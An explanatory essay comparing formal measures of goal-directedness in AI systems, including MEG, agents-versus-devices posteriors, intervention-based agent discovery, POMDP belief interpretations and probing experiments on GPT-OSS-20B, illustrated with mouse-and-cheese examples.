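Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every utility should not change a score. Doubling does change the result of an older method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, if one inserts a known utility function and leaves β at 1. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability is then −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones. MEG's score stays the same because the best β halves when the utilities double, which leaves the predicted policy unchanged.

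MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying the utilities by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change MEG. Since the number can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. They suggest that readers who find this odd put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy that acts uniformly at random scores 0, and one that is uniquely optimal reaches the upper bound. A task with ten two-way choices allows a score of up to 6.93 nats, compared with 0.69 for a single two-way choice. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy pursues the goal rather than acting at random, and a longer task gives more opportunity to collect it.

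If the utility function is unknown, one can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on a chosen target variable. For the variable "gets the cheese" there are effectively only three, which assign more utility to getting the cheese, more to not getting it, or the same to both.

A theorem implies that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, then its MEG with respect to cheese is at least as high as its MEG with respect to hunger. The proof converts each utility function over hunger into one over cheese, by giving each cheese outcome the average utility of the hunger levels that follow it. Every policy then has the same average utility under both functions, so any prediction available from a hunger goal is also available from a cheese goal. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate goals "pseudo-terminal",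 because behaviour doesn't distinguish them from final ones. The theorem also implies that if an agent's present actions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, any evidence of a goal for next week is also evidence of a goal for tomorrow.

This inequality holds for every policy, much as min-entropy is at most Shannon entropy for every distribution. But both scores come from the same measure, so the inequality doesn't show how MEG relates to other definitions.

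### What the observer has to supply

MEG has three inputs. The observer first needs the system's policy, or enough complete trajectories to estimate the average in the formula.

The second input is a model of the environment. The observer must be able to run other policies in the environment and record what happens, so a log of past behaviour is not enough, though the model need not be an explicit causal diagram. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a second mouse makes this much harder. If each mouse reacts to the other, the first mouse's environment depends on what the second expects it to do. Standard methods for solving such games require computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

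Third, the observer chooses the variables, and this choice alone can determine the result. If the target variables include the mouse's own moves, every deterministic policy has the highest possible MEG, because some utility function rewards exactly those moves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) present a more general result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They let the observer choose both a goal and the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. Every system is then optimal for some choice, though that choice may be trivial, and a system is uniquely optimal for some choice if and only if it is deterministic. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which contains the proofs, they question whether behaviour can distinguish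 agents from non-agents even in principle. To separate them, a measure must restrict the goals it considers or penalise complicated ones.

Leaving out a relevant variable has the opposite effect. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk through grids to a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps were towards the key. In grids with two optimal routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key about two thirds of the time. An observer who scored only progress towards the goal square would treat the key's effect on the model as noise.

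Even with the right variables, the score covers only the situations the system actually meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can lead the system into different parts of the environment, so their scores can differ by any amount.

### Tests on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row. A wind sometimes blows it one square further up than it meant to go. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. They calculated MEG both for this reward and for the best utility function they could find by training a small neural network.

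In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy except that it acted at random with probability ε. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and MEG for the learned utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Both were close to zero at ε = 0.8. At ε = 0.1, the agent nearly always made the best move, but its MEG for the true reward was less than a tenth of its MEG for the learned utility function. MEG for a known reward depends only on the average reward, and random moves beside a cliff can lower that average sharply, so a few of them probably removed most of the agent's score for the true reward.

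The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal to more squares.

| Goal squares | MEG, true reward | MEG, learned utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores for the true reward fall at first because doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing the goal when many policies do well. They rise slightly at four squares. The scores for the learned function hardly change, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour well.

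With one goal square, the learned function scored lower than the true reward. That shouldn't happen if the network can represent the true reward and the search finds the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may stop at a local optimum, so its result is only a lower bound.

### Agents and devices

Beating a random guess is a low standard, because a simple reflex can also be far from random. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the goal hypothesis with a stronger rival, the device, which is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. In the paper's terms, an agent has a goal, works out the best action for it, and takes that action except with error probability ε.

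The observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, so Orseau and colleagues average over all the candidates. The device mixture M_d is the weighted average of the probabilities that the various devices give to the observed actions, and the agent mixture M_g is the same average over goals and error rates. If "agent" and "device" are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

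P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose we watch the mouse ten times, five times with the cheese on each side, and consider only the goal of getting cheese. The device hypothesis has two unknown numbers, the probability of going left when the cheese is on the left and the probability of going left when it is on the right. The agent hypothesis has one, the error rate. If all values of these numbers are equally likely at the start, a mouse that goes to the cheese every time has M_g = 1/11 and M_d = 1/36, so it is an agent with probability 0.77. A mouse that goes left every time has the same M_d, but its M_g is 1/2772, so it is an agent with probability 0.013.

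A mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five on each side has a 0.65 probability of being an agent. After a hundred runs at the same rate, this rises to 0.84, and the probability for the mouse that never misses rises to 0.96. Both keep rising towards 1 with more runs. The posterior measures how sure the observer should be that the mouse has a goal, so it depends on the amount of evidence, while MEG stays at 0.19 for the mouse that sometimes misses and 0.69 for the mouse that never does, however many runs are observed.

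Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons, which were the agents' possible goals. The devices reacted to the square in front of them and their own last move, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table shows the surprise of each trajectory under the two mixtures, in nats. A lower number means a better explanation.

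| Trajectory | Surprise, device | Surprise, agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | nearly 0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | nearly 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | nearly 1 |
| Changes balloons midway | 64.5 | 30.3 | nearly 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

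These results agree with intuition, but some depend on which hypotheses the observer allows. The triangle that changes balloons counts as an agent only because the agent mixture includes changes of goal. Without them, its surprise as an agent is 92.1, and "device" becomes the more probable explanation. For the random triangle, both explanations are worse than guessing among four directions, which would give a surprise of 138.6, but the formula still divides all the probability between the two.

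The choice of rival also makes the posterior differ from MEG on simple systems. A thermostat that always switches correctly is uniquely optimal for keeping the room near its target temperature, so it has the highest possible MEG. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as short a description as "keep the room near the target". The Go program AlphaGo clearly counts as an agent, even if one uses only its policy network, which picks moves without search, because describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

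The device mixture could in principle contain every computable device, each with weight 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. Orseau and colleagues note that such a universal prior limits how far the two descriptions can differ. One of the programs is an interpreter for agents, which computes what an agent with any given goal would do. If the interpreter is c bits long, describing an agent as a device takes at most about c bits more than describing it as an agent. The odds in favour of "agent" therefore cannot exceed roughly 2^c, however long we observe the system.

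This is a loose linking theorem. Even with an interpreter of only 100 bits, the odds could reach 10³⁰ to 1. Orseau and colleagues also consider a "speed prior", which gives less weight to slow programs. Because the interpreter has to plan, which is slow, this prior makes the bound much weaker. It also means that almost everything may look like an agent, because agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues propose to compensate by penalising long descriptions of goals more heavily.

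### How the behavioural scores are related

The posterior and MEG both compare the probability of the observed behaviour under a goal with its probability under something else. In the mouse example, one can turn the posterior into MEG if the only device the observer allows is a coin flip. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the natural logarithm of the odds for "agent", divided by the number of runs, is about 0.170 after a hundred runs and about 0.189 after a thousand. Its limit is 0.193, the mouse's MEG. If the observer allows all the devices with two unknown probabilities, the limit is zero, because the right device predicts the mouse as well as any goal does.

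Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use another ratio, which compares two ways of drawing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. Their score G is the probability of drawing a given policy by the second method divided by the probability of drawing it by the first. If both methods are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the policy came from the second is G/(1 + G). This has the same form as the posterior of Orseau and colleagues, and Xu and Rivera compare the two themselves. When the sampling methods serve as the agent and device mixtures, G and the posterior always rank policies in the same order.

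The mouse has four deterministic policies, since it can go left or right in each of two situations. If the random rewards depend only on whether it gets the cheese, then "always to the cheese" and "always away from it" are each optimal half the time. Random choice picks each with probability one quarter, so both have G = 2, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69, the same as their MEG. The other two policies have G = 0. But if each combination of cheese position and move has its own random reward, all four policies are equally likely to be optimal and each has G = 1. Choosing variables that are too fine therefore gives every deterministic policy here a neutral G but the maximum MEG.

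In practice Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate G, and the evidence that it detects goals is mixed. In small random environments, the policies it rated higher tended to keep more options open and avoid standing still, as one would expect of reward-seeking policies. But when Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 actions of trained policies in a simulated taxi game so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifier rated the altered policies about as highly as the originals.

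### Putting Rényi entropies into MEG

Replacing the Shannon entropy in MEG with another entropy gives a closer parallel to the Rényi family. For a single decision among n actions, MEG equals log n minus the Shannon entropy of the most random policy with the same average utility. The mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on, already follows that policy, so its MEG is log 2 minus the Shannon entropy of its own policy. This is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, or 0.19 nats.

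One can therefore write down a version of MEG for each order α by subtracting the Rényi entropy of order α from log n, which gives the policy's Rényi divergence from random choice. This variant is only an illustration, and MacDermott and colleagues do not propose it. For the same mouse it gives these scores:

| Order | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 (MEG) | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| ∞ | 0.47 |

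The scores never fall as the order rises, because Rényi entropy never increases with order. The mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 at every order. Order 0 is a poor choice because any policy that makes every move at least occasionally scores zero. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses the same divergences to measure how concentrated a distribution is, and notes the same exception at order 0.

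All positive orders rank policies the same way when there are only two moves, but they can disagree when there are four. Suppose one mouse has an easy task, in which two of the four moves lead to cheese, and it makes each of those two with probability 0.5. Another mouse has a harder task with only one good move, which it makes with probability 0.7, and it makes each of the other three with probability 0.1. At order 1 the mouse with the easy task scores higher, 0.69 against 0.45. At infinite order the mouse with the hard task scores higher, 1.03 against 0.69. The ranking changes at an order of about 1.8, as it did for the fair coin and the lottery, because the probabilities are the same.

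The score of infinite order is the logarithm of how many times more likely an observer who knows the policy is to guess the next move correctly than one who guesses at random. For the mouse with the hard task, that factor is 2.8. The score of order 1 is the average evidence per run that the mouse isn't moving at random. An observer placing a single bet and one collecting evidence over many runs can use different orders without disagreeing about the mouse, just as a cryptographer and an engineer can use different entropies of the same source.

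The variant requires an extra choice when the mouse behaves differently in different situations. Shannon entropy is averaged over the situations, but there are several ways to combine entropies of other orders.

### A grid without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition by MacDermott and colleagues is too permissive when a goal is out of reach. They consider a mouse whose cheese has been taken away. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, and therefore optimal, so the definition can't distinguish a mouse that wanders at random from one that is pursuing cheese. They conclude that, under the definition, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

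MacDermott and colleagues reach the opposite answer by proving that a system has zero MEG with respect to any utility function it cannot affect. If no move affects utility, all policies have the same average utility. The maximum entropy policy set contains only the most random way of achieving that average, which is to move uniformly at random. The best prediction is then the same as a random guess, so the difference between them is zero, even for a mouse that always goes left.

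Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this theorem in a footnote. They reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get in the empty grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but each has zero goal-directedness. Similarly, when only one outcome is possible, the entropy is 0, which is both the lowest and the highest value possible, and nobody would call that outcome maximally uncertain.

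The objection is more serious for measures that divide by the best achievable score. In the empty grid, Everitt and colleagues' formula divides zero by zero, so as it stands it gives no answer, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach might in theory handle such cases.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse whose two moves both end in a black hole, and suspect that the theorem may not cover it, since the mouse does make a choice. The theorem as stated requires that no chain of causal arrows lead from the moves to the utility. But its proof uses only the fact that all policies have the same average utility, so MEG is still zero if the target variable records only whether the mouse ends up in the hole. If the variable also records the side from which the mouse fell in, some utility function will assign higher utility to the left side, and a mouse that always goes left will score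 the maximum. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how one sets up the model.

A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid for cheese seems to want it, even though there is none. Yet MEG with respect to cheese is zero for this mouse, as it is for one wandering aimlessly. An observer could tell the two apart by putting cheese in the grid and seeing which mouse goes to it.

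## Definitions that look at interventions or internal structure

Putting cheese in the grid to see which mouse goes to it is an intervention. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits the definition, because it would charge a different amount if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. MacDermott and Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, later helped devise MEG, which scores behaviour in one given environment.

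### A mouse on ice

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse cannot see it before choosing. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows how the best choice changes when an experimenter changes the ice or the placement of the cheese.

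| p (ends up where it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change goes left in the two middle rows. A clockwork mouse that always runs right behaves the same as the real mouse in the top row, so an observer who saw only those runs could not tell them apart.

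The mouse has to find out about the change, and Kenton and colleagues build this into their causal models by distinguishing two levels. Object-level variables describe what happens in a single run, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each of them has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that produces it. The rule for the position is given by p, the rule for the cheese is given by q, and the rule for the choice is the mouse's own decision rule. Suppose the mouse faces the task many times. If an experimenter shoves it into the left square during one run, this changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to prepare. Only a change of mechanism, such as changing the ice for every run, tests for agency, because the mouse can adjust to it after enough runs.

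### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms. Algorithm 1 takes in how the variables are distributed under each setting the experimenter can impose, and returns a graph with arrows between variables and between mechanisms. It tests whether one variable directly influences another by varying the first, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the second changes. In the ice example, it draws arrows to the mouse's decision rule from the rule for the position and the rule for the cheese.

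It then labels the arrows. The mouse cares about the ice only because its own position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to react to changes in p. Its interest in the cheese doesn't depend on anything the cheese leads to, so the arrow from the cheese's rule is "terminal". For this arrow to count as terminal, the mouse must also stop reacting to q when its choice no longer affects its position, because no choice then makes it more likely to get the cheese.

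Algorithm 2 takes in the labelled graph and returns a game graph, which marks each variable as a decision, a utility or chance. A terminal arrow runs from a utility's mechanism to a decision's mechanism, and the algorithm assigns variables connected by such arrows to the same agent. In this example, it labels the choice as a decision, the cheese as a utility and the position as chance. Algorithm 3 does the reverse, taking in a game graph and returning the mechanism arrows that experiments should reveal.

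Under five assumptions, Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the true game graph. Under similar conditions, Algorithms 2 and 3 undo each other, so the causal and game-theoretic descriptions contain the same information. This equivalence is an exact theorem, but it relates two descriptions of a system, not two measures of goal-directedness. The algorithms return labels rather than scores, so they cannot rank two mice that both adapt by how goal-directed they are.

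The assumptions are strong. Every agent must respond optimally to every change of mechanism, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule on any variable. One assumption also fails when a robot assistant and the person it helps share a utility, and Algorithm 2 then assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

As with MEG, the answer depends on the modeller's choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues consider three variables, which are the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is a decision whose utility is the thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find each answer reasonable for its model.

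### Rocks, thermostats and trained policies

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very effective at reducing the flow of water. Kenton and colleagues deny that the rock is an agent, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. Suppose somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is too cold, which now makes the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have made a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so it counts as an agent.

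The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Once learning has stopped, the trained policy generally keeps behaving the same way when its actions have new consequences, so it does not count as an agent. The training process does, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight rather than a defect, since much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from whatever created them.

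It follows that a plumber who chooses a rock to fit a pipe forms an agent together with the rock. Two identical rocks can block two identical pipes, one because it fell in and the other because a plumber chose it. The difference is in what would have happened if the pipes had been wider, so no record of what the rocks do will show it.

People count as agents because they would usually adapt if somebody told them about the change, and telling them is easy. This makes it less clear whether a trained language model counts as an agent. Its weights may be fixed, but a user can write in the prompt that two buttons have been swapped, and the model may then press the other one. An observer can describe this as a change of policy or as a fixed rule from prompts to actions. Both descriptions also fit a person who reads a warning sign. The observer must therefore decide which messages are news about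 how the world works and which are ordinary observations before applying the definition.

### Two objections to compression

Kenton and colleagues criticise the agents-and-devices approach of Orseau and colleagues, in which a system is an agent if a goal gives a short description of its behaviour. Their first objection is that very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress.

The example of the mouse on ice supports them. If the only goal we consider is getting cheese, the agent hypothesis has one unknown number, the mouse's error rate. The device hypothesis also has one, the probability of going right. If all values are equally likely at the start, the two hypotheses fit every possible record equally well, and the probability of "agent" stays at one half however many runs we observe. An intervention can distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose the mouse goes right in five runs, learns that the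 cheese is now usually on the left, and goes left in the next five. The probability of "agent" is then 0.996, provided that we consider only devices that cannot learn.

The second objection is that a compression test uses only what a system actually does, so it may count accidental success as agency, as with the rock. The rock is a weak example, because "stays where it is" is about as short as a description can be, and adding a goal would not shorten it. Long runs of accidental success are also rare. Ten correct choices in a row between two options happen by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

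The objection is stronger against behaviour that is neither accidental nor adaptive. AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues count as an agent, is an example. Training produced its moves, so they are not accidental. But a frozen copy of the network would play the same moves if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, so the copy is not an agent by the adaptation test. The two definitions classify it differently, and watching more ordinary games of Go would not resolve the difference.

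### States read as beliefs

Other definitions require knowledge of the system's internal structure. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer can describe the system as a Moore machine, which means knowing its internal states, how each input changes the state, and which output each state produces. The observer then tries to interpret the system as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a decision problem in which an agent receives signals about a world it cannot observe directly, and rewards depend on the state of that world and the agent's actions.

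An interpretation attaches a belief to each internal state, in the form of a probability distribution over the states of the hidden world. It has to satisfy two conditions:

1. When an input moves the machine into a new internal state, the belief attached to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief and the input.
2. The output of each internal state must be the best action for somebody who holds the attached belief and wants as much reward as possible over time.

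Biehl and Virgo propose to call a machine together with such an interpretation an agent.

Their worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. If the number is 0.2 and the machine receives signal 2, its update formula changes the number to 0.108, and the next output is 1. This description involves only arithmetic, but the same formula is Bayes' rule in a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. In that problem, the number is the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1, and 0.1188 is the point at which the best action changes.

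The real environment is not part of the input, so the beliefs have to be consistent with each other but may be false. An agent with a wrong model of the world can reason flawlessly and still do badly. Dennett asks whether assuming beliefs and desires improves prediction, while Biehl and Virgo ask whether the assumption is consistent with how the system works.

But consistency is easy to achieve. Suppose a mouse has one internal state for "smelled cheese on the left" and another for "smelled cheese on the right", and always moves towards the smell. We can interpret it as believing the smell comes from the cheese and wanting the cheese, or as believing the smell always comes from the side opposite the cheese and wanting to avoid the cheese. Both interpretations satisfy the two conditions.

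Every deterministic machine has an interpretation. The hidden world can be a copy of the machine's internal state, changing just as the machine does, and the reward can be 1 for the output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. Under this interpretation, the machine always has correct beliefs about the state of the hidden world and acts optimally in it. This construction is the internal counterpart of the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly what a system did. A definition based on internal structure therefore still has to restrict which goals it allows, just as the behavioural measures do.

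Besides a record of behaviour, Biehl and Virgo need the list of states and the update rule, which may support beliefs that never affect the output. For example, a mouse might remember where the cheese was yesterday but never act on the memory, so its inner states would contain information that its movements do not. In later work, McGregor and colleagues, including Virgo, dropped the internal state and interpreted only behaviour that an outside observer can see.

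### A world model and a search

A Moore machine's description doesn't specify how the machine computes its next state and output, so the look-up table and the planner can have the same states and update rule. People who talk about "agent structure" want to distinguish them, and usually have three parts in mind. A world model represents how the surroundings work and changes as observations come in. A planning module proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. The system then uses a representation of values to pick the action with the best predicted outcome. An expected utility maximiser has this structure in its ideal form, but a system with a rough model and a limited search could have it too.

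A table that lists an action for every possible history of observations can copy any planner's behaviour exactly. With one yes-or-no observation per step, the table must cover about a million histories after 20 steps and about 10³⁰ after 100. A bound on program length therefore excludes large tables, but a short program that behaves well need not be a planner. For example, the rule "keep a hand on the left wall" gets a walker out of any maze that has no loops.

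A system can have agent structure without adapting, or the reverse. A chess program with the rules built in has a model, a search and a measure of which positions are good. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, the program would keep playing by the old ones, so it fails the adaptation test unless its programmers count as part of the system. A mouse that learns only by trial and error passes the test, given enough runs, though it may never imagine the result of a move before making it.

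Applying the definition requires the program, or some way of finding the three parts in a trained network. It also requires standards for how good the model must be and how much searching is enough, and there is no agreed formula for either. Some writers look for something more specific, a "goal slot" whose contents the system optimises. Xu and Rivera mention reasons to doubt that training produces one. For example, residual networks, a common design, behave like collections of short and fairly independent paths, which seem ill suited to a long search. But that evidence is about a single pass through a network, and a language model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes, each of which can use the results of earlier ones.

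### Training methods read from activations

One can also train a classifier on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, rather than look for particular parts. Xu and Rivera used this method to test their definition on language models, although they define goal-directedness by behaviour and call their definition agnostic about internal structure.

If only a few situations bring any reward, a policy has to look far ahead to reach them. Xu and Rivera therefore treat policies that suit such sparse rewards as more goal-directed than policies that suit rewards spread over every situation. To imitate this difference, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. One version learned from every token of each text, and the other from a single token picked at random. The classifier learned to tell the two versions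 apart by their activations.

They then tested the classifier on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It rated the single-token copies as the most sparsely trained, followed by copies trained on ten tokens per text, which were not in its training data, and then copies trained on every token. Its accuracy on densely trained models was above 70%. It also classified a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which gives one learning signal per text, as sparsely trained about 66% of the time.

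The classifier therefore detects something that carries over between data sets, but it probably has little to do with goals. In a grid, a sparse reward changes which policy is best, but in the language model, the loss on a randomly chosen token is on average the same as the loss over all tokens. Both versions of the model were therefore trained towards the same target, one with a noisier signal, and the classifier could succeed by detecting the noise.

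Xu and Rivera's method needs access to the activations and a set of correctly labelled examples, neither of which a record of behaviour provides. They acknowledge that, outside toy examples, nobody has a list of systems known to be more or less goal-directed, and that treating a training method as a sign of goal-directedness assumes the hypothesis under test. They also tested only one kind of model and warn that the classifier may have learned quirks of their training procedure.

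### The weights of a thousand networks

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such classifier can work. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to tell apart two clusters of random points, and the clusters differed between the tasks. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. When there were enough networks for a reliable result, neither kind of classifier did better than chance.

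Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network. They attribute this to multiple realisability, the idea that very different mechanisms can implement the same goal. They concede that their classifiers' limitations might explain the result, but since both kinds of classifier failed, they think the cause is more fundamental.

The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the classifier failed to identify from the weights which task the network learned. Anyone with the weights can identify the task by running the network on points from both tasks and seeing which clusters it separates, unless one boundary happens to separate both pairs of clusters.

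Symmetry may be the reason. In a linear network with a hidden layer, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden unit does not change what the network computes. If training starts from random weights, each of these weights is as likely to end up positive as negative, whichever task the network learns, so a linear classifier can learn little from them. A non-linear classifier could in principle multiply the layers together and recover the boundary, but it would have to learn to do so from at most 1,000 examples.

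It is also hard to see the two tasks as goals, because the networks just sort points. Their outputs have no consequences that they could take into account, they do not adapt after training, and they contain no search. Failing to recognise a sorting task from raw weights is weak evidence about whether one could recognise a plan to obtain cheese, or to keep control of a server, from a large model's activations. This failure also does not refute Xu and Rivera's experiment. Their language models were all copies of one original, so the same position in two copies probably had much the same role, which is not true of networks trained separately from scratch.

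Multiple realisability remains a serious problem when the systems differ in design. A classifier trained on the activations of LLaMA-2-7B cannot take as input the activity of a mouse's brain or of a network with a different number of units. Entropy avoids this problem because a coin and a forest both give a probability distribution.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. They imagine a mouse that has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. An experimenter could test which it prefers by offering it a yellow block and some white cheese. But in a world where all cheese is yellow and nothing else is, someone inspecting the mouse's brain would find only "yellow", and would need knowledge of the world to conclude that the mouse is after cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite work on real mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found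 brain activity that tracked the animal's progress through a task and did not depend on an explicit representation of the goal. A search for the goal itself might miss such a mechanism.

### Actions checked against decoded beliefs

A 2026 test by Arghal and colleagues combines both kinds of evidence. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids, and first examined its behaviour. The model chose good moves less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when they mirrored or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it was not relying on a habit such as going right.

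A wrong move may mean that the model isn't pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing the goal with an inaccurate internal map of the grid. To distinguish these explanations, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network as a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probe predicted whether each square contained the model's own position, the goal, a wall or nothing, and was right for about 70% of squares. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%, so the activations contain the information but not in a simple form. The reconstructed maps were blurred. They showed walls poorly but usually placed the goal in roughly the right area, on average less than two steps from its true position even in the largest grids.

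Arghal and colleagues then computed the best moves on the reconstructed map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58% were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's errors may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

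This resembles a practical version of Biehl and Virgo's definition. The probe takes the place of the map from internal states to beliefs, and the comparison of moves checks whether the actions are optimal given those beliefs. The method doesn't check whether the beliefs change according to Bayes' rule. The probe also learned from the true grids, so it gives the best available guess about the real world, which may not be what the model believes.

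The 58% figure also needs a baseline, because one or two of the four moves are typically optimal on any map, so some wrong moves would match the reconstructed map by chance. Slightly more of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid (about 87%) than on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues suspect that they lost information by reducing a blurred map to one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the share of moves that counted as optimal rose above the share for the real grid, but more candidates also make it easier for any move to count as optimal.

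Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans, using another probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The probe predicted all ten at once, so it could not work out later moves from earlier ones. Before the model began to reason in writing, the probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for blind guessing. After the reasoning, its accuracy on the next move rose to 66.5%, but longer sequences became harder to predict, and the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid towards its next move.

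A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can intervene on the model's internals. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else, and checked whether its choice of move changed. Replacing a single layer at the places where they had read the map had no effect. The move changed only when they replaced all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is much like showing the model another grid, so it does little to test whether the map guides the moves. Earlier work on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello did find an internal representation of the board that affected the model's output. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether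 the map in GPT-OSS-20B affects its moves.

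## Whether a change of parameter can turn one definition into another

Changing α from 1 to infinity gives a coin's min-entropy instead of its Shannon entropy, using the same two probabilities. The definitions of goal-directedness are not related in this way. An observer who has measured a mouse's MEG cannot change a number in the formula to learn whether the mouse adapts, or whether it plans, as the example of four mice that behave alike shows.

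### Four mice

Each mouse lives in the grid where the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and always goes to the cheese. The mice differ in how they choose their moves.

- The fixed-table mouse has a table with two entries, "cheese on the left, go left" and "cheese on the right, go right".
- The fixed-map mouse has a map of where each move leads. It imagines both moves and picks the one that ends at the cheese, but its map never changes.
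- The table-rewriting mouse has the same table and learns by trial and error, replacing any entry that keeps failing.
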